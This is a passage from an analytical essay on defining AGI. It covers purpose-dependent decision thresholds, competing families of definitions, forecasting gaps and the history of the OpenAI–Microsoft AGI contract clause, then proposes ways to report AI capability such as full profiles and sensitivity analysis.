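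Purposes also differ in how much certainty they need. Suppose that failing to restrict a dangerous system would do r times as much harm as restricting a safe one. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + r).

Suppose that failing to act when general AI has been reached would do 20 times as much harm as acting when it hasn't. A regulator should then act if the probability that it has been reached is above 4.8%. A panel deciding whether a company has met the terms of a contract by reaching general AI might instead require a probability above 50%. If both put the probability at 30% based on the same evidence, the regulator should act, but the panel should not find that the company has met the terms.

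J. E. Aguilera Briones makes a similar distinction in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. A definition meant to trigger early protection can tolerate false alarms, one meant for forecasting should follow measurable trends, and one meant only to give people a shared vocabulary can be vague.

If every purpose has its own threshold, though, it's not obvious that "AGI" still names anything. The word "adult" remains useful even though countries set different ages for voting, driving and buying alcohol, but age is a single number, so anyone old enough for the strictest rule is old enough for all the others. AI systems vary in many ways at once. One might be able to replace accountants but not design a weapon, and another the reverse, so neither would be further along.

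Todd's distinction between a tool and an addition to the workforce is a reason to keep one threshold at the human level. He also worries that announcing AGI early would make people complacent when they saw that little had changed. A system that matched the best people at everything would pass nearly any sensible test, whatever the test's purpose, so "AGI" could mean only that kind of system. But the term would then apply too late to inform many decisions, because dangerous abilities could arrive earlier, and so, as Todd accepts, could the automation of AI research.

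### A disagreement that evidence may not end

A more pessimistic position is that people will keep disagreeing about AGI even when they have all the evidence. Aguilera Briones argues that definitions of AGI count different kinds of achievement, and that choosing between them requires a judgement about which abilities matter. Because that judgement can't be derived from test results, he concludes that somebody has to choose and that more results can't be relied on to end the dispute. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that competent people will argue endlessly over certain terms in art, politics and morality because people use those terms to evaluate things as well as describe them.

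Aguilera Briones sorted definitions into five families and rated one example from each as high, partial or low on five criteria, such as whether it specifies a test and a comparison group. He then applied the families to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks:

| What the family counts | Example | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
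| Performance on tasks | A composite written for the exercise | Could pass, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of workers | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about replacing labour |
| Position on a scale | *Levels of AGI* | Not reached |
| A human mental profile | *A Definition of AGI* | Not reached |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests | Not reached |

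He also considered people who refuse to set a threshold at all, and they give no verdict.

Aguilera Briones picked the definitions, devised the families, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and he says that independent scoring is still needed. He checked whether the result depended on the families by regrouping them himself. The task-performance family was also at a disadvantage because its example was the only one he made up rather than took from a published source. It got the worst ratings, with four lows out of five. A real argument such as Chen and colleagues' might have scored better, since they at least describe tiers of evidence.

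His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. ARC Prize now lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, so the skill-learning family's result may no longer hold. The best objection to his argument is that new evidence can change the verdict within a family, and if AI eventually passed under all five families, hardly anyone would care which was correct. He can reply that regulators and investors have to decide before then. The disagreement could last for years, and the people with money at stake could pick the definition in the meantime.

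In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart also find incompatible values and assumptions in definitions of AGI. In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and a larger group argued that researchers should stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. They wanted several more specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. One objection is that a shared ambition like "curing cancer" can hold a field together even when nobody can define it. But medical researchers still need to say which cancer a trial is for, and the 2025 group asked AI researchers to be similarly specific about their goals.

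### Near the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a more relaxed view and compares reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago doesn't need to decide yet between San Francisco and San Jose, because the two are about 50 miles apart and the drive is about 2,000 miles. The driver needs an address only when they get close. Likewise, vagueness about AGI does little harm while every version of it is far away, but it matters when some versions are near.

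Irving's comparison works only if the definitions are close together relative to how far away general AI is, and the 2023 survey answers suggest they are not. Researchers forecast that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, which is almost four times as far from 2023. Irving's defenders could fairly reply that the two questions described nearly the same achievement, so most of the 69-year gap came from their wording and order.

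Metaculus's two AGI questions fit the comparison better. Their median dates were about 1.9 and 5.2 years away in early 2025, and about 0.9 and 4.1 years away in October 2026. The gap between them hardly changed, but the later date went from less than three times as far away as the earlier one to more than four times as far. Somebody planning for the next two years now has to consider the difference, which they could largely ignore in 2025.

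Vagueness is a problem for only some comparisons. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people can't do everything but are still immensely more general than Deep Blue, the chess computer. That is clear without an exact threshold. Astra is a harder case because it is close enough to human ability for the choice of list and baseline to matter.

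### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tied a large amount of money to AGI, a vaguely defined goal, and then had to decide what to do as they approached it. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some of its "pre-AGI technologies", according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The contract became public years later as an exhibit in a court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

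The charter's wording is open to interpretation, so the outcome depended heavily on who would apply it. OpenAI gave that job to its own directors, stating that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). Microsoft's licences didn't cover AGI, so the board could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best technology by deciding that a system qualified as AGI. M.G. Siegler, a technology commentator, calls this a "huge conflict of interest".

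According to press reports that Willison recounts, a 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is much easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but an AI that did one extremely profitable thing, such as trading shares, could pass without being general.

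In October 2025, the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the result:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for developers, would last until AGI.
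- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came sooner, so less depended on the panel's verdict. A panel was clearly better than letting one side judge, but OpenAI's announcement didn't include the panel members' names or a definition of AGI. Siegler asked how the panel would define AGI when nobody else could, including the two companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier.

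On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They dropped the arrangement in an amended agreement announced on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new terms, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison reads it as the end of the clause.

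A little over four months after that, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea, according to Huxiu. Around the same time, Altman said that OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. Under the October 2025 terms, those differences could have had financial consequences. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from the order of events, which is sensible because companies have many reasons to prefer fixed dates.

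### Better ways to report

OpenAI and Microsoft solved their problem by replacing a threshold with dates, and neither can dispute whether a date has passed. But the terms don't change with what OpenAI builds. If OpenAI built a system tomorrow that could do every job, it would still owe Microsoft payments through 2030. Fixed dates may suit two companies, but a safety rule that took effect in 2030 regardless of what AI could do would be a poor one.

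Publishing a system's whole profile, which Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. both recommend, is another remedy, and it keeps the link to ability. It avoids weights and pass rules and lets readers apply their own. Someone hiring an AI to do accounts, for example, can ignore its score for music. However, a profile still depends on a domain list and human baselines. It also doesn't determine whether a system counts as general AI, so a law or contract can't use it without adding a rule. Journalists will probably average the scores, which reintroduces weights that nobody has defended.

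A second approach is to calculate the verdict under many reasonable choices and report them all. The invented system scored 95 in mathematics, 80 in report writing and 40 in multi-day projects. Two sets of weights (equal, or based on working time), two baselines (all adults, or skilled workers) and three pass rules produce 12 verdicts, and the system passes in three. But the count depends on which choices are included, so an evaluator who wanted a better result could keep adding easy versions. For example, including the shorter list, which omits projects, adds six verdicts. The system passes in all six, bringing its total to nine out of 18.

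It is more informative to say what would change the verdict. Suppose projects have a weight of w, and the other two domains share the rest equally. Under the average rule, the system's lead over all adults is

37.5 × (1 − w) − 30 × w,

which is zero when w is about 0.56. So the system passes as long as multi-day projects count for less than 56% of the total. Two people who disagree about whether it is "better than the average adult" can then argue about how much projects matter. This takes more work to explain than a headline score, and most readers won't want a formula, but it tells them what they disagree about.

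Fixing the threshold in advance prevents both sides from moving it after they see the results. Marcus and Brundage did this for their bet and named the kinds of judges they would need. But fixed tests become less useful over time, as organisers cancel contests, answer keys turn out to be wrong, and companies train on the questions. Aguilera Briones would therefore allow revisions if evaluators announce them openly, keep a record and apply them only to future results. He praises ARC Prize for replacing its first benchmark with a harder one, but notes that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Even a definition fixed years in advance can leave nearly everything to the judge, as the one in the 2019 contract did.

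The remaining option is to stop asking about AGI and use narrower milestones. Todd suggests several, including AI that can automate coding, AI research, most remote work, or the production of its own chips and power supply. He gave AI a 25% chance of automating AI research before 2029. Such milestones are more relevant to the decisions people face, but they don't measure generality, and reaching one is only weak evidence about the others.

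They can also be just as vague. In 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported that they would "define what that means" when the time came. Todd's milestone for AI research has a more definite test. A company meets it when giving up its AI would slow progress more than firing all its human researchers. Companies are unlikely to run that experiment, but their staff could estimate the result, and outsiders could ask how they made the estimate.
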